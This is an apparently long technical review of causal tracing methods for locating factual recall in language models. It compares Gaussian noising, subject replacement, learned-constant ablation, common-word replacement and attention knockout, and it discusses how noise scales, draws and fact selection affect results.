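In the main experiment they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL and moved the window up through the model. Noise gave a clear peak near layer 16. Replacement gave a much weaker peak that hardly stands out from the rest of the curve, whether they measured by probability or by logit difference. They repeated the comparison with windows of three and ten layers. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement.

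Restoring one MLP layer at a time produced no strong peak in the middle layers with either kind of corruption, under either measure. So the sharp curve that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL depends on both adding noise and restoring a window of adjacent layers together. The peak is low when the subject is replaced instead of noised.

Part of the effect of windows comes from measuring it in probability. Under noise, windows of three and five layers peaked at 1.40 and 1.75 times the sum of their single-layer effects on probability, similar to the ratio of 1.59 for ten layers. A ratio of that size can arise even when the layers' effects on log-odds simply add. Suppose that two layers each add 1 to the log-odds of an answer whose corrupted probability is 8%. Restoring either one raises the probability by about 11 points, and restoring both raises it by 31, which is 1.4 times the sum. This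 can't be the whole explanation, because windows typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% in the combinations Zhang and Nanda tried, including those measured by logit difference. They suggest that a window may also stop corrupted information from passing through the restored layers, or that several layers may together compute something that none can compute alone.

As in GPT-2 XL, the concentration in the early-middle layers of GPT-2 large is more pronounced with noise than with replacement, for windows of both three and five layers. The GPT-J plots cover five-layer windows at every token under both corruptions, but they were used to check the choice of measure, and no number is given for the gap between noise and replacement.

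### The last subject token stands out more under replacement

Noise produces a higher peak effect across layers, but replacing the subject concentrates the effect more at the last subject token. For five-layer windows in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the sum by the effects at the middle subject tokens, so a ratio above 1 means the last token matters more.

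| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise at k = 3 | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is corrupted with noise, the last subject token appears less important than the middle ones, as measured by logit difference. This conflicts with the account of Meng and colleagues, who also used noise. When the subject is replaced by another subject, the last token appears more important than the middle ones by both measures, though only slightly by logit difference.

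The ratios sum over all layers, including the first three, where restoring the MLP outputs has large effects for reasons that have little to do with facts. If those effects were larger at the middle tokens, they would lower the ratio even if the effects around layer 16 stayed the same. A ratio computed over layers 10 to 25 alone would be more informative. Still, given the table, it is hard to argue that noise exaggerates every kind of localisation.

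### In arithmetic, replacement gave the sharper peak

Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-J on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each prompt gave two worked examples and then an unfinished problem, such as "17 + 58 =". The numbers ran from 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 23 for multiplication, because the tokeniser splits large numbers into several tokens. They drew 200 prompts and discarded those that the model got wrong. They then either added noise to the two numbers in the unfinished problem or replaced them with two other random numbers. In both cases, they restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token of the prompt.

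Noise doesn't always give a taller peak than replacement. For addition and subtraction, the effect under replacement was concentrated up to four times more sharply across layers. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

This counterexample is limited evidence about factual recall, though. It comes from restoring the last token of the prompt, which never receives noise directly, while the disputed peak is at the last subject token, which does. It also comes from restoring single layers, and on facts neither method gives a strong peak with single layers.

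The noise may also have been too weak. A model with no information about either number in a sum, each anywhere from 1 to 250, could hardly give the correct total a probability above 1%. Yet Zhang and Nanda report that the correct answer usually kept a non-negligible probability under noise, so some information about the numbers probably survived.

That leftover probability strongly affects one measure. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, whose earlier study of arithmetic supplied the set-up, used a score in which one term divides the rise in the correct answer's probability by its value after corruption. If restoration raises the probability by 5 points, the quotient is 50 when the starting value is 0.1% and 0.5 when it is 10%. With this score, replacement gave an extremely pronounced peak, which Zhang and Nanda attribute to the tiny denominator. The fourfold figure comes from probability and logit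 difference, so it doesn't depend on this score.

### Does the smaller peak show that noise inflated the larger one?

The gap on facts has two possible explanations. Noise may create most of the peak, in which case replacement shows its true size. Or both curves may be accurate, and differ because bringing "Paris" back in a run with no particular landmark is a different task from bringing it back in a run about Kinkakuji. A gap in probability can't tell us which explanation is right, because the two corrupted runs start from such different places.

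Each pair is used in both directions, so every corrupted prompt is also a clean prompt. This means that under replacement the mean logit difference in the corrupted run must be −6.85, the clean mean with its sign reversed. If noise removed all information about the subject, the mean would be about zero, because any bias towards "Paris" in one direction would cancel in the other. Restoration therefore has to close a gap of 13.7 under replacement and about 6.85 under such noise.

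Suppose that restoring some window closes a fifth of the gap in logit difference under both methods, and that "Paris" and "Kyoto" are the only possible answers. Under replacement, the logit difference rises from −6.85 to −4.11, and the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.1% to 1.6%. Under noise, the logit difference rises from 0 to 1.37, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%. The increase in probability is about twenty times larger under noise, although the fractional recovery is the same. A real vocabulary has many other cities, so the factor would differ, but the increases in probability could easily differ by two to five times even when both methods give the same fractional recovery for a layer.

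Normalised logit difference removes this problem, at least in the simplest case. Let L be the clean logit difference, and suppose that a window of MLPs contributes an amount a towards its own subject's answer. Under replacement, restoration removes the contribution to "Kyoto" and adds one to "Paris", so the logit difference rises by 2a out of a gap of 2L. Under noise there is no contribution to remove, so it rises by a out of a gap of L:

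$$\text{replacement: } \frac{2a}{2L} = \frac{a}{L}, \qquad \text{noise: } \frac{a}{L}$$

The two curves have different heights, which wouldn't happen if contributions simply added up. The layers above the window therefore probably respond differently in the two corrupted runs.

### If the two methods ask different questions

Replacing the subject with another subject traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components whose output depends on whether the subject is Merkel or Biden. It misses components that encode that the answer should be a country or that the subject is a political leader, because their output is much the same in both runs.

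The same holds for the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji. If a middle MLP adds the information that the subject is a landmark, restoring its output in the Kinkakuji run adds nothing new, but in a noised run it might add a lot. This easily explains a taller peak in probability, since anything that makes famous cities more likely helps "Paris". It explains a taller peak in logit difference less easily, because landmark information should help "Kyoto" about as much. The information would affect logit difference if later layers needed it to read the rest of the subject's vector, for example if an attention head had to detect a landmark before copying its city.

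Replacing the subject also introduces a rival answer. In the replaced run, the embeddings, the other subject tokens and all the MLPs outside the window still represent Kinkakuji. If later layers strengthen whichever city is ahead, they will keep adding to "Kyoto" after the restoration. Under noise, no city is far ahead, so a small push towards "Paris" may be enough for later layers to strengthen it instead.

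In the example above, suppose the later layers add 1 to the logit difference in favour of the leading city. Under noise, restoration gives 1.37 and the later layers add 1, so the normalised score is 0.35. Under replacement, "Kyoto" still leads, so the later layers behave as before and the score stays at 0.2. Noise can therefore give a higher peak, 1.7 times as high in this invented example, without any breakdown in the model.

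Replacing the subject can also inflate scores, because the model then favours a rival answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model will make the favoured answer less probable and so raise the logit difference. If a patch halved the preference for "Kyoto" without supplying anything about the Eiffel Tower, the logit difference would rise from −6.85 to about −3.4, a score of 0.25. The same damage in a noised run would not change the logit difference on average, because the noised model has no average preference between the two answers. Because this bias raises replacement's scores, it can't explain why replacement has the lower peak. Some of that peak may come from damage to "Kyoto" rather than recall of "Paris", and plotting the two answers' logits separately would show how much.

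### If noise inflates the peak

Most of the evidence that noise disrupts the model's workings comes from cases where noise made restoration less effective, such as the indirect-object task and early layers in the study of language-switching triggers. On facts, noise makes restoring the MLPs more effective, so an explanation based on disruption must also explain how disruption raises the peak.

The most plausible explanation is that restoring MLP outputs repairs some of the damage done by noise. Noise leaves traces of the Eiffel Tower in the embeddings, but the disrupted layers can't use them. Restoring five or ten clean MLP outputs together might make the subject's vector normal enough for later layers to use those traces, so part of the recovered "Paris" would come from the embeddings, not the MLPs. This could not happen under replacement, because the prompt no longer contains the Eiffel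 Tower. Repair would also fit the stronger effect of restoring several layers at once, since one clean output among dozens of disturbed ones would repair little.

No one has tested for such repair on factual prompts. It could occur alongside the effects of shared information and rival answers, and the gap probably has more than one cause.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The existing pairs would allow a control that Zhang and Nanda didn't run. It would add noise to the Eiffel Tower prompt, then insert the clean MLP outputs from the Kinkakuji run instead of the Eiffel Tower's own. If the window carries only information about its own subject, the Kinkakuji outputs should push the answer towards "Kyoto" about as strongly as the Eiffel Tower outputs push it towards "Paris". If the clean outputs mainly repair the damage from the noise, both insertions should push the answer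 towards "Paris".

For example, suppose that inserting the Eiffel Tower outputs raises the logit difference by 1.5 and inserting the Kinkakuji outputs lowers it by 0.5. Half the difference between the two changes, 1.0, is specific to the subject, and half their sum, 0.5, is a general benefit. This general part might include repair of the noisy run, which any clean output might provide, as well as landmark information, which only a landmark's outputs would supply. Telling the two apart would require also inserting outputs from a subject of another kind, such as Honus Wagner.

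Splitting the 145 pairs by how similar their two subjects are would test the role of shared information without any new prompts. If shared information is what lowers the peak under subject replacement, dissimilar pairs like Schreckhorn and Afghanistan should give higher peaks than similar pairs like the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji, and so come closer to the result with noise.

The competing answer's effect would show up in wider windows. If later layers follow the leading city, the curve for subject replacement should rise steeply once the window is wide enough to put "Paris" ahead of "Kyoto". Using a replacement subject with no strong answer, such as an invented landmark, would also test this, because the prompt would still be natural but "Paris" would have no competing answer to overcome.

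Zhang and Nanda leave the reverse experiment, copying corrupted states into the clean run, to future work. With subject replacement, this means inserting Kinkakuji's MLP outputs into the Eiffel Tower run and measuring how far the score for "Paris" falls. The baseline is then an ordinary run, whose states all come from the same prompt. A peak in the middle layers would support the original account of the MLPs, although a low curve could also mean that other layers hold the same information and make up for the loss.

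### Replacement in later models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison between noise and subject replacement on factual prompts in a model from 2025 or 2026. Several studies have used replacement, or something close to it, without also testing noise.

The clearest result comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), which used replacement because of the warning about noise. The paper compares Mamba, a language model with neither attention heads nor MLPs, with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. For 400 facts from six relations, the researchers swapped each subject for another from the same relation with a different answer, such as Michael Jordan (basketball) for Pelé (soccer).

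Restoring full states in Mamba had strong effects at the last subject token in the early-middle layers, where Meng and colleagues had found the early site in GPT-2 XL using noise. In Pythia, restoring MLP outputs in ten-layer windows had an effect at the early site but not the late one, while restoring single layers barely showed a pattern. So the early site doesn't depend on noise, and neither does its link to MLPs with wide windows. The study didn't include a noise run on the same facts, so we can't tell whether noise would have made the peak higher.

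*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) corrupted the subject by replacing it with a mask token, which avoids both noise and a rival answer. The models it studied see this token constantly in training, because they learn by filling in masked words. In LLaDA-8B, restoring the MLP outputs at the subject tokens gave an effect of 0.917 for layers 0 to 8 and 0.207 for layers 18 to 25, and the overall pattern held in Dream-7B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* had found an early MLP site in LLaDA and Dream using noise at k = 3, so the two corruptions broadly agree about where the effect lies.

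The figure of 0.917 is weaker evidence that the MLPs recall facts than it seems, however. The restored block starts at the bottom of the model, where the first MLPs may do little more than pass on which token they received. Restoring them at every subject token could amount to putting the subject's name back. A window starting at layer 4 or 5 would better test whether the MLPs recall facts.

Larger autoregressive models have had only coarse tests. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" to patch Llama-3.1-8B eight layers at a time and a Qwen model nine layers at a time. That is too many layers at once to locate a narrow peak. The prompts also listed the possible answers, so the model could choose the country from the list instead of recalling it.

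Comparing noise with subject replacement would be most useful in Qwen, because Choe and colleagues found, using noise, that its early attention layers matter more than its MLPs. If replacement gave the same result, the difference from GPT-2 would look more like a real difference in how the models recall facts. Choe and colleagues have already assembled 100 prompts with single-token subjects on which all their models give the same answer. These subjects are easy to pair because their lengths always match. When Choe and colleagues ran these prompts, the early MLP pattern remained in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In every model, though, the effect grew at the first word after the subject, so a comparison that restored activations only at the subject token would miss part of it.

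## Which other ways of removing the subject avoid the noise scale?

Many facts have no suitable partner for subject replacement. Covariance-matched noise needs no partner, but the experimenter still has to choose its strength. An experimenter can avoid both problems by replacing the subject with a learned vector or some common words, or by leaving the subject intact and blocking the last token's attention to it.

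### Learning one vector to stand in for every subject

Li and Janson call their method optimal ablation. It replaces an internal value with a constant, the same for every prompt, and picks the constant that damages the model least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with $a$ in place of the original value, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows as the two outputs differ more. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson generally start from the value's average over the prompts and improve it by gradient descent.

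Li and Janson use this constant to separate deletion from spoofing. A random vector drawn without regard to the prompt can't do better on average, because its expected loss is the average of the individual vectors' losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. If three possible vectors had losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, drawing one at random would give an average loss of 0.53, compared with 0.2 for the best constant.

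This rule works for constants because a constant contains none of the original embedding. Fitting the constant sets its length as well as its direction, so there is no scale to choose, and there are no random draws to average over. The rule can't choose a noise multiplier k, because added noise does less damage as k shrinks. Minimising the loss would give k = 0, which makes the corrupted run identical to the clean one.

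### How the learned vector changes the map of GPT-2 XL

Li and Janson traced facts in GPT-2 XL with noise and, separately, with a learned constant. They used Meng and colleagues' prompts, added similar ones from later work on factual recall, and kept those that the model completed correctly. They fitted the constants on 60% of the prompts and compared the two methods on the other 40%. They set the noise by the per-coordinate version of the three-sigma rule.

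On the test prompts, the correct answer had a mean probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% under noise and 8.7% with the learned constant. The constant lowered the probability more than the noise did, even though Li and Janson fitted it to do as little damage as possible. This is probably because a noised embedding still contains the original and the constant doesn't.

They then restored attention or MLP outputs at all the subject tokens, at the last subject token, or at the last token of the prompt. They did this for single layers and for windows of five and nine layers, and scored each restoration by the share of the lost probability that it recovered:

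$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \max(0,\; P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{restored}})}{\text{mean of } P_{\text{clean}} - \text{mean of } P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If restoration raises the answer's probability above its clean value, the prompt counts only as fully recovered. Averaging over prompts before dividing keeps a few prompts with tiny total effects from distorting the score. Li and Janson also set negative scores to zero. Their printed formula takes a minimum with zero, which can't produce the positive scores they report, so they evidently computed a maximum.

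| Outputs restored, in windows of five layers | Recovered under noise | Recovered with a learned constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last prompt token, best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the last prompt token, average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLPs at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLPs at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

For attention at the last prompt token, the constant gives a much sharper map than noise. Its best window, layers 30 to 34, recovers 25 times as much as the average window around layers 15 to 23, while the best window under noise recovers only about three times as much. With the constant, attention layers 30, 32 and 34 also each recover more than 8% on their own. At the subject tokens, windows of nine attention layers have small positive effects from layer 0 to layer 30 under noise, but the effects are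 concentrated in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30 with the constant.

The MLP results bear more directly on the disputed peak. Restoring MLPs at every subject token recovers about the same share with noise as with the constant. Restoring them at the last subject token alone gives 57% of that effect with noise but only 32% with the constant. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the last subject token is not a uniquely important early site, and suggest that earlier subject tokens matter more than researchers had thought.

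The learned constant is the second method without noise to give a lower MLP effect at the last subject token than noise does. With subject replacement, the lower effect could be due to the rival answer it puts into the prompt, but a constant that stands for no particular subject should introduce no strong rival. This makes it more plausible that some of the effect under noise comes from traces of the subject that survive in the noised embeddings.

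Two other explanations remain. The constant leaves a lower starting probability, which shrinks effects measured in probability. It might also supply the general information that an MLP would otherwise add, such as that the subject is a place.

Subject replacement and the learned constant gave partly different results for the last subject token, but the two comparisons measured different things. Zhang and Nanda compared effects at separate tokens and found that the last subject token stood out from the middle ones more under replacement than under noise. Li and Janson compared restoring one token with restoring all of them together, and found that the last subject token contributed a smaller share with the constant than under noise.

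### What the constant depends on

Replacing the subject with a fitted constant avoids choosing a noise scale, but requires choosing which prompts to fit the constant on. If 80 of every 100 prompts had the answer "Paris", a constant that makes the model answer "Paris" regardless of the subject would fit these prompts well, so the corrupted run would keep some of the data's answer frequencies. A constant fitted on landmarks would probably also preserve the information that the subject is a landmark, while one fitted on a mixture of landmarks, athletes and gadgets couldn't preserve the category of every subject.

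Testing on held-out prompts guards against overfitting the constant to individual facts, which is a real risk because each constant has 1,600 adjustable numbers in GPT-2 XL. But the test prompts come from the same collections as the fitting prompts, so we can't tell from this split how the curve would change with a different mixture of relations. Fitting on one set of relations and tracing on another would test this.

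The reported error bars don't cover this uncertainty either. They extend two standard errors on each side, which Li and Janson calculate with a formula for the ratio of two averages measured on the same prompts. The formula accounts for the choice of test prompts but treats the constant as fixed, so the error bars leave out any variation from fitting the constant on a different 60% of the data.

Li and Janson also fit a separate constant for each component they restore, choosing it to make the restored run as good as possible. Every point on the restoration curve therefore has its own corrupted run. A window may score well partly because its constant was fitted to work well with it, so a high score is less convincing than a low one. The 11.1% at the last subject token is informative because the fit found no constant that made those MLP outputs do better on the fitting prompts. A full map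 also takes a lot of compute, since single-layer tracing alone needs 288 fits (48 layers, two kinds of output and three choices of token position). Using one constant, fitted without restoring anything, would make the layers easier to compare and take far less compute.

A more serious worry is that a learned vector could push the model into doing the task in a way it normally wouldn't. Li and Janson checked for this in GPT-2 small, though not with causal tracing. They kept a few hundred connections between the model's components and replaced everything else with learned constants. On the indirect-object task, randomly chosen connections gave a loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for connections selected by their search method. On the greater-than task, the losses were 0.90 and 0.03. Evidently, the constants couldn't make arbitrary parts of the model perform the tasks. The tracing results also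 suggest this, because fitting the vector could have produced an effect for attention layers around 15 to 23 but produced almost none.

Optimal ablation also agrees fairly well with token replacement where both are possible. On the indirect-object task, the two methods' rankings of attention heads and MLPs had a rank correlation of 0.907. For the other ablation methods that Li and Janson compared with replacement, the correlation ranged from 0.590 to 0.833.

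### Replacing the subject with common words

Replacing the subject with common words avoids fitting a noise scale. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* tested this replacement on its trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase. The researchers had expected the model to write ordinary English under noise, but in 6 of 10 test cases it produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags.

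They then replaced the phrase's embeddings with those of words drawn at random from a pool of 50 common single-token words, such as "the", "of" and "and". From layer 7 upwards, the two corruptions gave nearly the same recovery. Restoring the last MLP's clean output recovered about 62% of the effect under noise, and the result with common words was within about 3 points of that. The exception was layer 3, where recovery was 1% under noise and 47% with common words.

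*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* concludes that the kind of corruption affects none of its structural claims, but the evidence is better for some claims than for others. The claim that the whole signal passes through the last prompt token held up at all three layers retested. The claim that the order of the trigger's tokens matters rests largely on comparing the model's outputs on intact and scrambled triggers, which involves no corruption.

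The claim that recovery rises most steeply at layers 4 and 5 is much less secure. When common words replaced the noise, recovery had already reached 47% at layer 3, so the steepest rise may have come earlier. The rerun covered only layers 3, 5, 7, 15 and 31, which are too few to locate it. The researchers also retested only the last layer's MLP, so it is unclear whether that MLP still has the largest effect with common words.

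The task was not factual recall, and these measurements say nothing directly about a peak at the last subject token.

Replacing "The Space Needle" with common words would give a prompt such as "of the and the is in downtown". Each embedding belongs to a real token and no other landmark is named that could suggest a different answer, but the string isn't a sentence. "This famous old building is in downtown" would be more natural, but it reveals that the subject is a building. So the choice of words still affects how much information the corruption removes, and it can't be reported as a number like k.

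### Blocking the path from the subject to the answer

The experimenter can also leave every embedding clean and cut a connection inside the model. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this called attention knockout. At each token, an attention head scores that token and every earlier one, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero. If the weights at "downtown" are 0.5 on "le", 0.3 on "The" and 0.2 on itself, blocking "le" raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

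Blocking attention tests a prediction of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis. If MLPs first add facts to the vector of the last subject token and attention later copies the answer to "downtown", blocking that attention in the lowest layers should do little harm, while blocking it above the layers where the facts appear should destroy the answer. This method adds no noise, so noise can't create or inflate the pattern.

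Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly. They stopped the last token from attending to the subject in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. This lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% in the middle-upper layers of both models. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The pattern was the same for windows of 1 to 21 layers, except that blocking attention to the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect.

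They also blocked all the subject tokens except one. When the last subject token stayed open, the prediction usually survived. When only an earlier subject token stayed open, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This supports placing the early site at the last subject token, and the test doesn't corrupt the input. The result is also compatible with Li and Janson's result on earlier subject tokens, because MLPs at those tokens can contribute information that attention moves to the last subject token and then to "downtown".

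The layers also match, since attention had its largest effect under Li and Janson's constant in layers 30 to 34, about two thirds of the way up GPT-2 XL and within the region where attention knockout does the most harm.

Attention knockout shows when the last token receives information from the subject, but it doesn't show which component added the answer to the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL by setting the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers. They converted the subject's vector at layer 40 into scores for vocabulary tokens, took the 50 highest, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the high-scoring tokens include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

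Setting the outputs of early MLPs to zero cut the share of such tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This suggests that MLPs matter more, although Geva and colleagues place their contribution in lower layers than Meng and colleagues do. The 88% may overstate the MLPs' effect, since an output of zero is abnormal. On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson found that replacing the median component's output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero.

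### Do later studies find the same layers?

Later studies also found that the last token reads the subject fairly late. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard et al., 2025) used 672 prompts that all the models in its main comparison answered correctly. Blocking the path from the subject to the last token did the most damage in what the paper calls the late-intermediate layers of GPT-2 models of three sizes. The same was true of variants of Llama 3 and Mistral, and of Mamba models, for which the paper had to define an equivalent of attention.

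*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 in several languages and also found that subject information mattered most in later layers.

These studies agree only coarsely, because each window typically covers almost a fifth of the model or more. The results can't distinguish layer 28 from layer 32 in GPT-2 XL, for example. The studies agree less about the relation words. Geva and colleagues found that the last token takes in information from these words before it takes in information from the subject. Endy and colleagues found the same early reliance in GPT-2, but Mamba models relied on the relation words mainly in later layers. In EuroLLM and mT5, these words mattered in both early and late layers.

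Fierro and colleagues also ran causal tracing on the same models, with noise at k = 3. They found an early MLP site at the last subject token in EuroLLM, and in mT5 the site extended across all the encoder layers. They found no early MLP site in XGLM, although its last token still read the subject late. A model can therefore read the subject late with or without an early MLP site. Attention knockout supports the second half of Meng and colleagues' account, in which attention copies the answer, but does not test the claim about MLPs.

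Using noise, Choe and colleagues found that early attention layers matter more than MLPs in Qwen-based models. They then tested the role of the components more directly with knockouts, which block the output of each module. They report that this confirmed the contribution of early attention in the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

### How attention knockout can mislead

Cutting connections can also produce abnormal states. In GPT-like models, blocking the first token in the prompt hurts the prediction whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. This would matter for the Space Needle prompt, whose first token, "The", is part of the subject.

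*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses an ablation that lets each token attend only to the first token and itself, to keep the model in a reasonable state. In Mamba-1, when Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from drawing on itself in the last nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to almost 1, whatever it had been before. They have no explanation for this yet.

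Information about the subject can also bypass the block. It may have reached "Downtown" in a lower layer, or it may have reached "is" and been passed on from there. Blocking several adjacent layers reduces the first kind of leakage, but a wider window gives a less precise location and does more general damage to the model. Endy and colleagues' nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models, which may be why those models seemed much more sensitive.

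*Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a model reads a list of described options, controls for general damage by blocking other kinds of connection in the same layers. The equivalent control for factual recall would be to block the same number of tokens outside the subject. If that lowered the answer's probability by nearly as much, the drop from blocking the subject would be weak evidence that the subject in particular matters.

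Blocking and tracing can also point to different layers in the same model. In the study of language-switching triggers, tracing with noise showed the signal reaching the last token at layers 3 to 7, while blocking access to the trigger tokens identified layers 0 and 17 as critical. The researchers consider the results consistent, with layer 17 playing a secondary role, but they couldn't establish what that layer does.

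### The methods side by side

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves | Free choices | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noising | Most of the subject information that the model can use | Traces of the subject's embeddings, and the relation words | Noise multiplier, source of σ, number of draws | Abnormal inputs can disrupt later layers, and surviving traces can inflate a peak |
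| Subject replacement | Whatever differs between the two subjects | The kind of subject, its token length and the relation | The partner subject | Misses information that the two subjects share, and adds a rival answer |
| Common words | The subject's identity | Token length and the relation | Word pool, number of draws | The prompt may not be a sentence, and the evidence comes from a planted trigger |
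| Optimal ablation | Everything specific to one subject | Whatever the fitting prompts have in common, possibly including frequent answers | Fitting prompts, loss function, one constant or one per component | The constant adapts to the prompts and to the component restored |
| Attention knockout | The direct path from subject to last token in the chosen layers | Clean embeddings, and information that travels by other layers or tokens | Window size, tokens blocked, treatment of the first token | Information leaks round the block, and the test doesn't reach the MLPs |

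## How should a noise scale be chosen, tested and reported?

Gaussian noising needs no partner subject or fitted vector, so many researchers still start with it, and most keep the 2022 setting of k = 3. Among seven papers from 2025 and 2026 that corrupted embeddings with Gaussian noise, five used this setting: Choe and colleagues, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, *Trust, but Don't Verify* and *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. Seven papers are too few to establish how common it is across the field.

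The other two departed from it. Venhoff and colleagues tried every whole-number multiplier from 1 to 10, which suits a comparison between models that may tolerate noise differently. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* replaced the embeddings with noise of one σ. Noise used this way doesn't need to be as strong, because none of the original embedding remains for it to mask.

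Researchers agree less about how many draws to average and which prompts to keep.

| Study | Noise | Draws | Prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust, but Don't Verify* | k = 3, added | 10 per prompt | Message threads in which at least one source disagrees with the analyst |
| *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* | k = 3, added | 1 per fact | Single-token answers, clean logit difference of at least 1.0, drop under noise of at least 0.5 |
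| *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* | k = 3, added | 1, held fixed | One prompt |
| *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* | 1σ, replacing the embedding | 5 per prompt | 30 prompts |

### A recent experiment in detail

*Trust, but Don't Verify* shows how these choices interact. Its main model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, reads a thread in which four sources disagree about a number, then estimates the number itself. The researchers added noise to the words in which an analyst presents a figure, then restored clean states one layer at a time across 64 layers. They repeated this for seven regions of the prompt, including surrounding text they expected to have no effect.

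They scored each run by its expected first digit, the average of the possible digits weighted by their probabilities. A model that gives 80% to "8" and 20% to "4" scores 7.2. They divided the recovery by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and clipped extreme values because some gaps were close to zero.

Many of the tiny gaps probably come from the design. When most of the other sources support the analyst, the presentation hardly affects the model's estimate, so adding noise to it changes little. The measure can also hide changes, since an estimate that moves from 71% to 78% keeps the same first digit.

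The paper's main result is that restoring text with valid statistics and restoring text with impossible statistics give nearly identical curves. This probably doesn't depend much on k, because both curves use the same noise scale. The layer at which the last token overtakes the presentation text is less certain. It falls between 46 and 52 in all nine combinations of scenario and presentation, but all nine used k = 3. The 224 prompts behind each curve are also variations on one scenario, so the confidence bands don't cover how much the result would change with a new scenario.

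### Error from the random draw

Suppose an experiment averages a restoration effect over $F$ facts with $D$ independent noise draws each. If the effect varies between facts with standard deviation $s_f$, and between draws for the same fact with standard deviation $s_d$, then

$$\text{standard error of the mean} = \sqrt{\frac{s_f^2 + s_d^2/D}{F}}$$

If the measured effect has a standard deviation of 1 across facts and 1 across noise draws for the same fact, then 128 facts with one draw each give a standard error of 0.125. Ten draws per fact lower it to 0.093 at ten times the compute. Doubling the number of facts, still with one draw each, lowers it to 0.088 at twice the compute. One draw per fact is therefore reasonable for an average over many facts, although *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* lists its single draw as a limitation.

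For a map of one fact, the error from the draws is $s_d/\sqrt{D}$, which is 1 with a single draw and 0.32 with ten, and adding facts can't reduce it. The formula also assumes fresh noise for each fact. If every fact received the same noise vector, the errors from that vector would be shared across facts, and a larger sample wouldn't average them out.

### Facts that the noise happened to damage

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* needed 390 records to find 256 usable facts for Qwen3 and 581 to find 256 for Mixtral, so the two models were tested on differently selected facts. Because the filter covers tokenisation and confidence as well as damage from noise, these counts don't show how many facts withstood the noise.

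The study also used the same noise draw to select a fact and to measure it, which overstates the damage. Suppose a fact's logit difference drops by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between draws, and the cut-off for selection is 0.5. About 42% of draws would select this fact, and the drop in those draws would average 0.86, more than twice the true average. Selecting facts with one set of draws and measuring them with fresh draws would fix this with little extra compute.

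*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* avoids this bias by selecting facts using only the clean run. It starts from 1,209 facts and keeps those each model answers correctly, so each model still gets its own subset. For a comparison at matched confidence, it also drops facts with a clean probability below 0.1, which leaves 835 facts for LLaMA and 548 for LLaDA.

That cut-off doesn't fully solve the problem of small gaps. A fact with a probability of 0.6 in the clean run and 0.58 in the corrupted run passes it easily, yet has a gap of only 0.02.

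### Differences between facts

An average curve may describe few of the facts it averages. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing in GPT-2 XL with Meng and colleagues' settings. Many individual facts didn't show MLPs acting early and attention acting late. In one example, from Meng and colleagues' own paper, MLPs had an effect at both the early and late sites.

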